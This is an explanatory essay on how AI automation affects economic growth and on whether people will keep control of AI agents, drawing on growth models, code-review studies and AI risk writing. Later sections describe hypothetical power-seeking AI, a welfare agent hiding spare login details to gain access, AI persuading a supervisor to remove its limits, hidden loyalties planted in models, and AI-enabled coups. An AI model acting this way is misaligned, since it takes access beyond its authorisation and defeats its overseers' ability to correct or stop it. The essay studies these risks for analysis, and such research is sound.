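At σ = 0.5, increasing the share of tasks automated from 90% to 99% raises output from 10 times its old level to 100 times. Most of the possible gain depends on the last few tasks, so keeping a person in the work can greatly reduce growth.

Jones and Tonetti (2026) derive the same formula in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* and apply it to two cases. In the first, software is unlimited. Because software accounts for about 2% of US output, this would raise output by about 2% at σ = 0.5, and by less than 1% at their preferred value of 0.3. In the second, AI does all cognitive work, in unlimited quantity, and they put that work at a third of output. They report a gain of 18%, although the formula gives 19%.

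Both results assume that the amount of labour in the remaining human tasks stays the same. If the displaced cognitive workers all moved into those tasks and were as good at them as the people already there, they would double that labour, and the same equation would give a gain of about 48%. This is much larger but still a one-off, equal to about 20 years of growth at 2% a year.

The results also depend heavily on σ. Jones and Tonetti take their value of 0.3 from a meta-analysis of how easily firms substitute capital for labour. They cite other recent estimates of 0.4 to 0.7, but argue that all such figures are upper limits for σ, because some of the substitution economists observe is firms automating new tasks. They also note that chips now hold about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that pays for computers has fallen since 2000, from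 around 4.3% to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would probably have devoted a growing share of their spending to it.

### Automation since 1950

Jones and Tonetti used this framework to ask how much automation has contributed to past growth. If automation means only the switch from a worker to a machine, it contributed nothing, because firms switch when the two cost the same, so switching saves them no money. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving while people get only slightly better at the same task.

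They measured this gain through total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. In US private business it grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023. Over that period, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If firms had kept improving their machines but automated no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth would have disappeared, because the tasks still done by people would have held output back.

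The weakest part of this accounting is its measure of automation. No historical series records which tasks firms had automated, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks and estimate how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. The estimated automated share was about a third in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They call this step "heroic", and the results depend heavily on it. If the true pace of automation was half the chatbot's estimate, the machines' advantage falls from at least 3.6 points a year to at least 0.1. The result also varies with σ, but less. With σ at 0.1, freezing automation would still have eliminated at least 57% of productivity growth.

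### Two simulated futures

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model, which creates a feedback loop. Automation raises output, some of the output pays for research, and new ideas improve the machines, which makes further automation worthwhile. They run the model with machines across the economy improving either as fast as they have in private business as a whole or as fast as they have in the computer industry.

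At the slower speed, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. At the faster speed, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income cannot be a literal forecast, and even the starting rate is about double the US economy's actual growth rate.

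Jones and Tonetti also vary whether machines eventually take over every task. In one path they do, in another people keep 3% of tasks for good, and in the third the human share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. If people keep 3%, growth eventually slows to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. But at the slower speed of automation, the three paths are indistinguishable for 75 years. For planning this century, the pace of automation therefore matters more than whether people keep a few tasks forever.

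Jones and Tonetti's measure of how strongly progress feeds further progress leads to the same conclusion. Growth settles at a steady rate if the measure is below 1 and explodes if it is above 1. The measure is 0.95 in the private-business setting and 2.06 in the computer setting. In the private-business setting, growth would eventually reach 19% a year, but only extremely slowly. Even in the computer setting, the remaining human tasks delay the explosion by about 40 years.

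These figures come from version 0.4 of the paper, dated 29 March 2026, which Jones and Tonetti mark as preliminary. The numbers have changed between versions. In *Past Automation and Future*, Balsinde summarised a February 2026 talk in which they attributed around half of past growth to automation and put the machines' advantage at 5% a year. In July, Bayesian Investor's critical blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) cited a fastest scenario of 13% growth by 2040, with σ at 0.2. All three accounts describe the same general pattern of slow acceleration.

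### Could growth explode anyway?

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that growth could be much faster. They model several research sectors that help one another, as when better software speeds up chip design. New ideas get harder to find as a field advances, which slows growth. But automated research creates two feedback loops that speed it up. Each sector's discoveries improve research in the others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

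In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity, meaning growth that accelerates without limit, within six years. The simulation assumes the full automation of software research, so it cannot help predict when that will happen, and Jones and Tonetti expect weak links to delay it. Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks exist, but find that they do not overturn the result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough.

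At σ = 0.5, if the tasks left to people make up 10% of original costs, output can rise at most tenfold while people keep all of those tasks. That ceiling rises by about 2% a year if the share shrinks by 2% a year, and doubles every year if the share halves every year, even though people still do something essential throughout. The two papers can therefore reach different conclusions about growth even though both include weak links, because they predict that people will give up their tasks at very different speeds.

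More AI researchers would not be enough if they could all do only the same tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the supply of automated research labour from the range of work that it can do. If AI can do a share α of research tasks, and L is the human research workforce, then even unlimited computing power cannot raise research capacity above:

L × (1/(1 − α))^(1/(1 − σ))

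The exponent is larger than in the earlier formula because researchers can concentrate on the tasks that remain. At σ = 0.5, AI that does 90% of the tasks raises the limit to 100 times what the researchers could do alone, and AI that does 99% raises it to 10,000 times. Running more copies of the same AI brings a laboratory closer to the limit but does not raise it. Growth slows if the range of tasks AI can do widens too slowly to offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, however cheap the copies become.

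Running more copies of an AI researcher may also bring diminishing returns. In the simplest models of self-improving AI, better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and their combined work speeds up the next improvement. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises the objection that research can't be fully divided among researchers working at the same time. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so a thousand researchers may not finish a project a thousand times sooner than one.

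*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) sets the strictest condition of these papers. It concludes that growth can accelerate by a factor of ten or more, but only if either all of production or all of research and development is automated. Growth could still speed up greatly with less automation. In Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation, it approaches 10% a year, about five times the recent rate, while people still do some tasks.

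Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, also offers a model for testing such assumptions, *GATE* (2025). In the model, investment buys computing power and better algorithms, which determine which tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" are available to do them. The extra output then pays for more investment. Users can change how strongly AI and human work depend on each other, how much computing full automation would need, and how costly it is to expand production quickly. They can also choose whether displaced workers move smoothly into the remaining tasks or leave the labour force for good. The same choice accounts for the difference between gains of 48% and 19% in the cognitive-work example.

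GATE is more useful for identifying which assumptions drive a forecast than for choosing between forecasts. It treats the list of tasks as fixed, reduces progress in algorithms to a single dimension, and leaves out limits on training data. It also assumes that a benevolent planner makes the choices that maximise consumption, so it shows what would be worth automating under ideal management. Real companies face competitors, regulators and customers, any of whom could speed up or slow down automation.

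Bayesian Investor accepts most of the weak-link model but expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. On this view, σ stops mattering once people no longer perform the scarce tasks, so growth depends on how soon robots can do general physical work. Bayesian Investor predicts that robots will match a typical person around the end of this decade, whereas Jones and Tonetti's slower calibration implies the 2040s or later. Bayesian Investor also argues that Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, are too old to show the effect of AI systems that transfer what they learn from one task to another.

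The data are certainly old for this purpose. The prediction about robots is much less certain, because it depends on a trend in cognitive tasks extending to physical ones and on the remaining hardware problems being ordinary engineering. Bayesian Investor also suggests that some tasks people keep, such as dementia care or professional sport, may not be needed for growth. That could be true of a single company's output, but national output includes care and sport. If people still want them when everything else is cheap, they will take up a growing share of spending.

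### More code, but few more releases

AI has already removed much of the human effort from writing code, a central task in the software industry. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined records of AI tool use with the activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It measured coding by the number of commits, or saved changes. Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, raised commits by 40%. The cumulative increase reached 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous ones.

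Most of that gain disappeared at later stages. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of projects rose by 50%, but releases rose by only 30%. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately and total usage did not rise. They attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks, and estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25. That is close to Jones and Tonetti's 0.3, although the two figures describe different things.

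A rough calculation shows how tight such a bottleneck could be. If σ is 0.25 and 180% more code leads to 30% more releases, the model implies that writing code accounts for about 57% of the cost of a release. Unlimited code would then raise releases by about 33%, only slightly more than the 30% already achieved. To increase releases much further, developers would have to speed up the rest of the work, such as deciding what to build, testing it and approving it for release.

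Other explanations are possible. Agents may save their work in smaller pieces than people do, in which case the rise in commits overstates the rise in useful code. Some projects may not have reached release yet. Developers also chose when to adopt each tool, and even careful matching cannot fully rule out that some did so just as they were getting busier. Usage may have stayed flat because people have only so much time to spend on apps, a limit that would remain even if every developer were taken out of software production.

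Radiology suggests a similar pattern. In his slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) recalls that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Jones's explanation is that they do more than read scans, so automating part of the job can make the rest more valuable. This is only one profession, but it shows that faster machines can raise demand for the people who work alongside them.

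### Which kind of autonomy do the models require?

In all these models, a task is automated if a machine can do it without a worker. The equations are the same however the machine does the task, so a factory robot that repeats the same weld counts in the same way as an agent that plans an experiment. The important condition is that output can grow without a proportional increase in human work.

Much faster growth requires machines to run unattended, because if a person must approve each piece of work, approval limits output like any other task. Suppose approval accounts for 5% of the original cost and machines do everything else without limit. Output rises 20-fold if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, or 3.6-fold if it is 0.3, and then stops rising unless approvers work faster or more are added. Setting limits in advance and checking one case in a thousand takes far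 less labour, so people can keep authority over the system while slowing growth much less. The managers of many automated decision processes already work this way.

Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people may keep for decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Nobody can write out the steps for these tasks in advance, so a machine that took them over would have to choose its own means of reaching the goal. Research has the same difficulty. Jones writes in his essay that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

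None of this requires machines that choose their own aims. In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms use whichever of machines and workers is cheaper for each task, and in GATE the planner wants more consumption. A machine that pursued something else would divert resources from both goals. Research is the difficult case because choosing the next question can look like choosing an aim. If people had to pick every question, they would become the weak link again. But a company could set a broad goal, such as a cheaper battery, and let its agents choose the questions that lead there. The agents would still be choosing only the means. The models do not show how often people would need to revise such goals, or how well they could judge whether the agents were still serving those goals.

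Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI leaves open how people would use systems that could work unaided. The weak-link argument implies that such systems would not produce much faster growth unless people handed the tasks over to them. Whether companies and governments would do so is a separate question. The risk of catastrophe is also a separate question, and Jones thinks weak links may speed up the risks even as they slow the benefits.

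Electrification changed the economy greatly while people stayed in charge. Electric motors took over much of the physical work in factories, but people still ran the machines, organised production and decided what to make. Jones notes that electricity and computers each changed the economy over about 50 years. Over the past 150 years, US income per person has grown steadily at about 2% a year, a nearly twentyfold increase. New technologies may have kept growth from slowing, but they did not speed it up.

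People tended the engines and looms throughout the Industrial Revolution, which is evidence against the view that a change of that size needs autonomous machines. But growth then started from close to zero, so even a modest rate was a dramatic change. A comparable acceleration today would start from 2%, and on the weak-link account people would have to give up their remaining tasks much faster than before. In Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation, firms begin by automating about 4% of those tasks each year, versus 1.7% in the slower one.

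## Will companies and governments keep people in charge of these systems?

Much faster growth would require people to hand over tasks to AI, but the growth models don't predict whether they will. If organisations tend to give configured systems more and more freedom, the two views of transformation describe successive stages. Automated decisions would reorganise institutions first, and later versions of the same systems would decide for themselves how to reach their goals. If people can resist that tendency, the two views remain alternatives, and society could keep setting the aims and limits of very capable software for decades.

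### Why tools might turn into agents

Before he wrote his definition of transformative AI, Karnofsky proposed that advanced AI could remain a tool. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would make the same calculation and then act on the result. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate calculating from acting in nearly all software, so people could have an extremely useful system without letting it act.

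Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that competition makes this arrangement unstable. If software needs nine hours to prepare a decision and a person needs one hour to approve it, removing the person saves a tenth of the time. If better software prepares the decision in six minutes, approval causes most of the delay, and removing the person makes the process eleven times faster. Gwern's own example is high-frequency trading, where a firm whose human overseer causes half the delay in each decision can never trade more than twice as fast, however much it improves its software. A rival might gain by replacing the overseer with software that is worse in most respects but quicker.

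People can also make the results worse. When grandmasters first played chess with programs as partners, they chose most of the moves and used the software to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, the human partners' mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicks on the wrong square. It is much harder to tell when a caseworker has started to make welfare decisions worse, because those decisions lack the complete rules and undisputed winner of a chess game.

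Gwern also argues that agents learn better. Software that can choose which data to collect and how long to compute makes better use of its resources, much as a medical trial that adapts to early results can often stop sooner than a fixed one. An agent can also match any tool by only answering questions, provided it has learned when that is best. But software could make these choices and still submit its answer for approval. Gwern accepts that laws and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

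The economist Daron Acemoglu treats the outcome as more open. In a 2025 op-ed in The Japan Times, he contrasted "AI as adviser", which gives recommendations to a human decision-maker, with "autonomous AI", which acts on the person's behalf. The Gulf Times version, *Two Models for Agentic AI*, gives a reason other than speed to choose autonomy. A company can train a negotiating agent never to compromise, leaving the other side no hope of softening it. A person whose AI adviser recommended the same hard line could still back down, so removing the person makes the threat more credible. Acemoglu warns that if everyone had such agents, they would push every conflict to the brink of breakdown.

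### Broad automation under human control

Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* describes a future of Comprehensive AI Services, in which AI matches or exceeds people in every field through many separate services. Each service performs a bounded task with limited time and resources. One might design a chip, for example, and another test it. Services could also automate the development of new AI, so rapid progress would not depend on a single system with long-term goals of its own. People would set the aims, though services could run unattended and choose how to carry out their tasks.

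This argument is about what is possible and leaves open whether someone would build a more independent agent anyway. The forum comment *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* objects that anyone who can build a safe general system from tools could probably use the same methods to build an unsafe agent. It also quotes Drexler's disclaimer that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated".

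Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control, but they agree with Gwern about step-by-step approval. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they write that requiring a person to approve every action usually either turns that person into a rubber stamp or lets a less safe competitor win. They disagree with him about what would replace it, and propose alternatives including audits, monitoring, reversible actions, limits on a system's access, and circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. For example, a company could let an agent pay invoices all day but deny it access to payroll, cap its daily spending, and delay each payment so that someone could cancel it.

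Narayanan and Kapoor predict that people will increasingly specify what AI should do and oversee how it does it, as factory workers moved from manual labour to monitoring assembly lines. They expect market forces to drive most of this change, because poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be good business. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which deployed its cars cautiously, leads the industry, whereas the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and was due to shut down. They think the companies' safety records helped cause these results.

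That argument works best when the organisation using the system suffers the consequences of its mistakes. Self-driving companies face lawsuits and can lose their licences after a crash. Under Robodebt, welfare claimants suffered for years from the government's errors and could not switch to another provider. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that companies may cut corners on safety when the harm falls on others, and they rely on regulation to stop this. They exclude military AI from their analysis. Gwern sees strong pressure towards autonomy there, because the US Air Force has struggled to recruit enough people to oversee its drones. The market argument therefore gives little assurance about governments, in either welfare or warfare.

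### When is it cheaper to keep people?

Companies might also keep people because replacing them completely costs too much. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models this choice. Better accuracy requires more data, computing power or larger models. Each improvement costs more than the last, and it saves less labour because less work is left to automate. A company minimises its costs by improving the software until the next improvement would cost more than the labour it saves.

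In an invented example, a company spends $100,000 a year on staff who inspect photographs for defects. Software that handles 90% of the work costs $10,000 a year, and each tenfold reduction in the work left for staff makes the software ten times as expensive. In the last column, 100 identical companies share the cost of the software.

| Share of work automated | Total cost for one company alone | Total cost per company if 100 share |
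|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 90% | $20,000 | $10,100 |
| 99% | $101,000 | $2,000 |
| 99.9% | $1,000,100 | $10,100 |

A company buying alone would stop at 90%, but companies that share the software would go to 99%. Li and colleagues find the same pattern in a model calibrated to 420 tasks involving computer vision, using a survey of 3,778 workers and other experts. When each firm develops its own system, automation is worthwhile for work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for these tasks, and most of the saving comes from partial automation. Shared AI services and agents make many more tasks worth automating, and the firms that adopt them typically automate most of each task.

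Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest outcome in the long run, but their evidence covers only computer vision, and they assume that language models have similar costs. Large AI companies already sell the same model to many customers, so the case in which customers share a system may be the better guide to what will happen. Keeping some workers also doesn't mean keeping them in charge. Staff who inspect the 1% of photographs that software can't handle have no control over the other 99% unless they have the time and authority to check those too.

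### What happened to code review

Software companies are a good place to test these predictions, because they use agents heavily and already have people approve changes. A programmer normally submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague reviews it before it joins the shared code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The study attributes a smaller increase, of about 46%, to adopting and using AI tools. This estimate compares each developer's output before and after adoption, relative to that of colleagues in the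 same months.

Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company closed the gap mostly by automating review:

| Pull requests receiving | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Because the total also tripled, these percentages imply roughly nine times as many pull requests with no human review. The number of pull requests that received a written human comment rose by about two thirds, much more slowly than the code grew. Colleagues still approved about half of all pull requests without comment. They may have read the changes carefully and had nothing to add, or they may have barely looked at them.

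He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly, and AI-written changes were no more likely to be followed by a bug fix than by a new feature. These measures can miss security flaws and code that will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues also could not tell whether the missing human reviews would have caught anything important. The company gave staff unlimited use of AI tools, so the researchers regard the productivity gains as an upper bound for the industry.

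Other evidence suggests that human review is declining in open-source software. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that human review comments per line of code fell in leading open-source AI projects as output grew.

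Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about human work also has some support. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at a large multinational company in July and August 2026. Of the 322 who answered questions about how their reviewing had changed, 71% said it had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. More than half said they spent more effort checking whether a change addressed the right problem. But developers who used AI to review code reported no less difficulty keeping up with the volume, and some interviewees said heavier workloads made their reviews shallower.

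Newman and colleagues cite two organisations with opposite policies on human code review. The software company StrongDM forbids it in its instructions to its agents, while the open-source project Debian requires it. Competition has not yet forced everyone to adopt the same policy, but Debian is a volunteer project, so it may face less commercial pressure than a software company.

### How much work do agents lead?

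AI companies are using agents to build their next models. Bodkin and colleagues report that Anthropic estimated its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work as of August 2026, and at least collaborates on more than 90%. Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the results. The 26% figure is evidence that Claude often decides how to do a task, but not that it works without approval or chooses its own goals. Anthropic produced the estimate itself, using its own models to rate the work, which is a reason for caution.

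Bodkin and colleagues point out that someone can approve work in this way without understanding it. They quote an OpenAI researcher who says he barely looks at raw code any more. They propose that independent auditors select pieces of research and ask the people responsible to explain them without help from AI. If those people could not, the company would have to pause the affected work until they could. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published oversight scheme for leading AI companies that yet imposes this condition.

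The tasks that agents can complete are also getting longer. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to do it, and estimates the length at which an agent has a 50% chance of success. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it estimated this length at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

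An agent with a 16-hour horizon completes only half of tasks that long, which is far too unreliable for most unattended work. If it were equally likely to fail at any point in a task, it would complete 90% of tasks lasting about two and a half hours, but it would reach 99% only on tasks lasting about 14 minutes. Real failures don't follow such a simple pattern, and people can sometimes repair them. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Companies therefore still have a commercial reason to supervise long tasks, as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, but that reason will weaken if agents keep improving.

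Large companies are adopting agents despite these limits. McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The adoption figure does not show how much freedom companies give their agents, because it includes both agents that ask permission at every step and agents that work for hours alone.

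The idea of successive stages fits software development better than government benefits. In software, agents have taken over more of the planning, and human approval has become more limited. The Dutch student grants department removed officials from routine decisions decades ago, but its software continued to apply rules that people had written. Organisations have more reason to let software decide how to do the work in programming and research, because nobody can write out the steps in advance.

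### Can AI outdo people at forecasting?

Narayanan and Kapoor are confident in human control partly because they think AI will rarely be much more capable than people who use AI. To make this claim testable, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They reason that these events involve a lot of unavoidable randomness and that skilled forecasters are already close to the limit of how accurate forecasts can be.

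Professional forecasters beat AI bots in all four quarterly comparisons from mid-2024 to mid-2025 that *AI forecasting in 2026* lists, though one of those leads could have been chance. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professionals were still ahead and projected that AI could pass them by mid-2027. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that this test compares constantly improving AI with human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objection is sound.

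On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament lasting about four months, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winning bot's developer says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Because the contest was live, the comparison doesn't rely on an old human baseline. But the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and questions about oil prices and a virus outbreak are not geopolitical forecasts in the sense Narayanan and Kapoor meant. Narayanan and Kapoor also specified trained people, ideally in teams, and the tournament did not test such teams.

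The prediction therefore looks much weaker than in 2025, but these results don't refute it. Even parity weakens the case for having a person check each forecast. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company writes that AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week, and asks how much human supervision it still needs. Policymakers, however, usually need to know what would happen if they took a particular action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on such questions about a year earlier, and that experts still thought it was worse at them than the top superforecasters.

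### Can AI persuade people against their own interests?

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. If AI were much better at this than skilled people, it might talk a supervisor into removing its limits, and human oversight would offer little protection.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In one, AI competed against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, to change people's views on UK policy through written conversation. The debaters chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Compared with a neutral chat, they moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did.

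People lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy, so that experiment does not test the prediction. Another experiment, in which people were asked to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, came slightly closer. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticised an earlier study that used a £20 bonus, because people often give to charity voluntarily. A £1 bonus is an even weaker test of self-interest, and people may be glad they donated.

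The experiments cast doubt on Narayanan and Kapoor's broader suggestion that skilled people are already close to the limit of persuasion, because none of the human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. But the effects mostly faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers detected no effect on a new donation decision.

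The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could supply. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants also mostly could not tell its accurate claims from its inaccurate ones. A supervisor reading an agent's long written case for a risky action could face the same difficulty. An organisation can limit how much the agent writes, but someone would still have to check whether its claims are true.

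## Which routes to catastrophe need an autonomous AI?

If an agent talked its supervisor into removing a limit, the damage would depend on whether people could still correct the mistake afterwards. Societies usually recover from badly configured systems because someone finds and fixes the fault, as the Australian government eventually did with Robodebt. For a catastrophe to last, something has to prevent the repair. The AI could resist it, which would take a great deal of autonomy, but the people who control the AI could also resist, competing companies could find the repair too expensive, or an epidemic could spread before anyone had time to act.

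### An AI that seeks power

The route that depends most on autonomy is one in which AI systems take power from people. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers systems with three properties:

- advanced capability, meaning that the system outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion;
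- agentic planning, meaning that it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world;
- strategic awareness, meaning that its model is good enough to work out what would happen if it gained computing power, or if people tried to switch it off.

AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, makes plans, but its model of the world covers only the board. A language model that writes a business plan on request isn't planning in Carlsmith's sense unless it chooses its output to advance an objective.

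In Carlsmith's argument, companies and governments have strong reasons to build systems with all three properties, because planning is useful in business, science and war. Developers find it much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that merely look good enough to deploy. Some deployed systems then seek power, since money, computers and influence help with almost any objective, and people permanently lose control. Carlsmith put the chance that systems with all three properties would be feasible by 2070 at about 65%, and the chance of the whole sequence by then at about 5%, which implies about 8% if the systems are feasible. In May 2022 he raised his estimate for the whole sequence to more than 10%.

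The welfare office's agent, for example, might hide a spare set of login details because it could recover more money with access to the payment system than without it. The agent would then be choosing its own aims, since the officials who set the goal would not accept this. The route depends on that choice but not strictly on unattended operation, since Carlsmith counts as agents some systems that can only answer questions. Such a system could give advice that increased its own influence, even if people approved every step.

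Carlsmith also gives a reason to think that a lasting catastrophe needs this kind of autonomy. He compares a harmful AI that does not seek power to nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. Such an AI can do great harm, but only with the power it already has, and it won't fight to keep that power when people take it away. He therefore finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and correct the problem in time, which anyone who proposes a route to catastrophe without a power-seeking AI has to explain.

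One objection to Carlsmith's route is that useful AI may not need all three properties, and he concedes much of this. Translation does not seem to need strategic planning, and people have often been wrong when they predicted that AI would need some human ability to do a human task. Self-driving cars, for example, manage with little understanding of the wider world. But the objection is weaker than it was in 2021, because companies now sell AI agents.

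A better objection is that power is useful for large, open-ended goals, but an agent whose only goal is to finish a report by Friday has little use for it. Carlsmith does not assume that a system's objectives are long-term, but his conclusion is more plausible if they are. The agent incidents of 2026 provide some early evidence on whether training produces such objectives.

### People who use AI to seize power

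Seizing a country has always required help from people who can refuse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces. Soldiers and police can disobey an order, overthrow the government, or stand aside while others do. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how AI could remove that restraint.

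A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems trained to obey one person. Someone inside an AI company could give its models a hidden loyalty, which the models might pass on when they help build their successors. A small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan strategy, design weapons and break into computers.

The AI would have to run unattended and choose its own means, because if it needed thousands of people to direct it, those people could refuse. The plotters, however, would set its aims. Training AI to obey more reliably therefore reduces the danger of misaligned power-seeking but can make a coup easier. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups, check models for hidden loyalties, and share access to powerful capabilities more widely. An AI force that refused illegal orders would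 restore some of the restraint that human soldiers provide, though somebody would have to decide which orders count as illegal.

Human-configured systems can help a would-be dictator too. For example, a government can use face recognition with a fixed threshold to identify protesters, but it still needs police officers willing to arrest them.

The main obstacle to such a coup is that rival companies and governments would probably have similar AI, leaving no small group with a decisive advantage. This would hinder a plot inside one company more than a coup by a president who lawfully commands the army's AI systems, because rivals with equally good software would not control the weapons. On Carlsmith's question about correction, the people able to correct the system would be the ones who gained from it. Past dictatorships have often fallen when their own forces stopped cooperating, but an obedient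 AI force might never do so.

### Institutions that stop needing people

People could also lose control without anyone plotting to take it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because of deliberate controls, such as votes and boycotts, and partly because they need people to function. In the US, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national output goes to labour, so companies have to sell things that people want and pay people to produce them. If AI did nearly all the work, most people would lose their wages, and with them most of their influence over what companies make.

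States could change for a similar reason. A government that depends on taxes from workers has to keep them educated and productive. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI profits to oil-rich "rentier states", which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Harmful ideologies have also had a natural limit, because an ideology that destroyed its followers lost its means of spreading. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology without human followers.

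The obvious remedies can shift the problem elsewhere. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would keep their purchasing power but depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Companies that profited from automation could also spend some of their profits lobbying against limits on it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might see what was happening and still fail to correct it, because each institution they could use to stop it would be losing its reasons to listen to them.

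All of this could happen even if every AI system did what its operator asked. Employers and governments would still need people unless the systems ran unattended and chose their own means in most jobs, but the systems would not have to choose their own aims. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each system follow its designer's intentions would not be enough to prevent this outcome.

The most extreme scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe is harder to explain without AI systems that have aims of their own. In it, almost all economic activity goes to AI operations that serve no human purpose, while people struggle to afford land and energy. Somebody has to pay for those operations. If people still owned the companies, they could take the profits and spend them on things they wanted. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some AI systems might effectively own themselves, but those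 systems would then have their own aims. A few human owners could also leave everyone else destitute, although that would be closer to a seizure of power than to humanity as a whole losing control.

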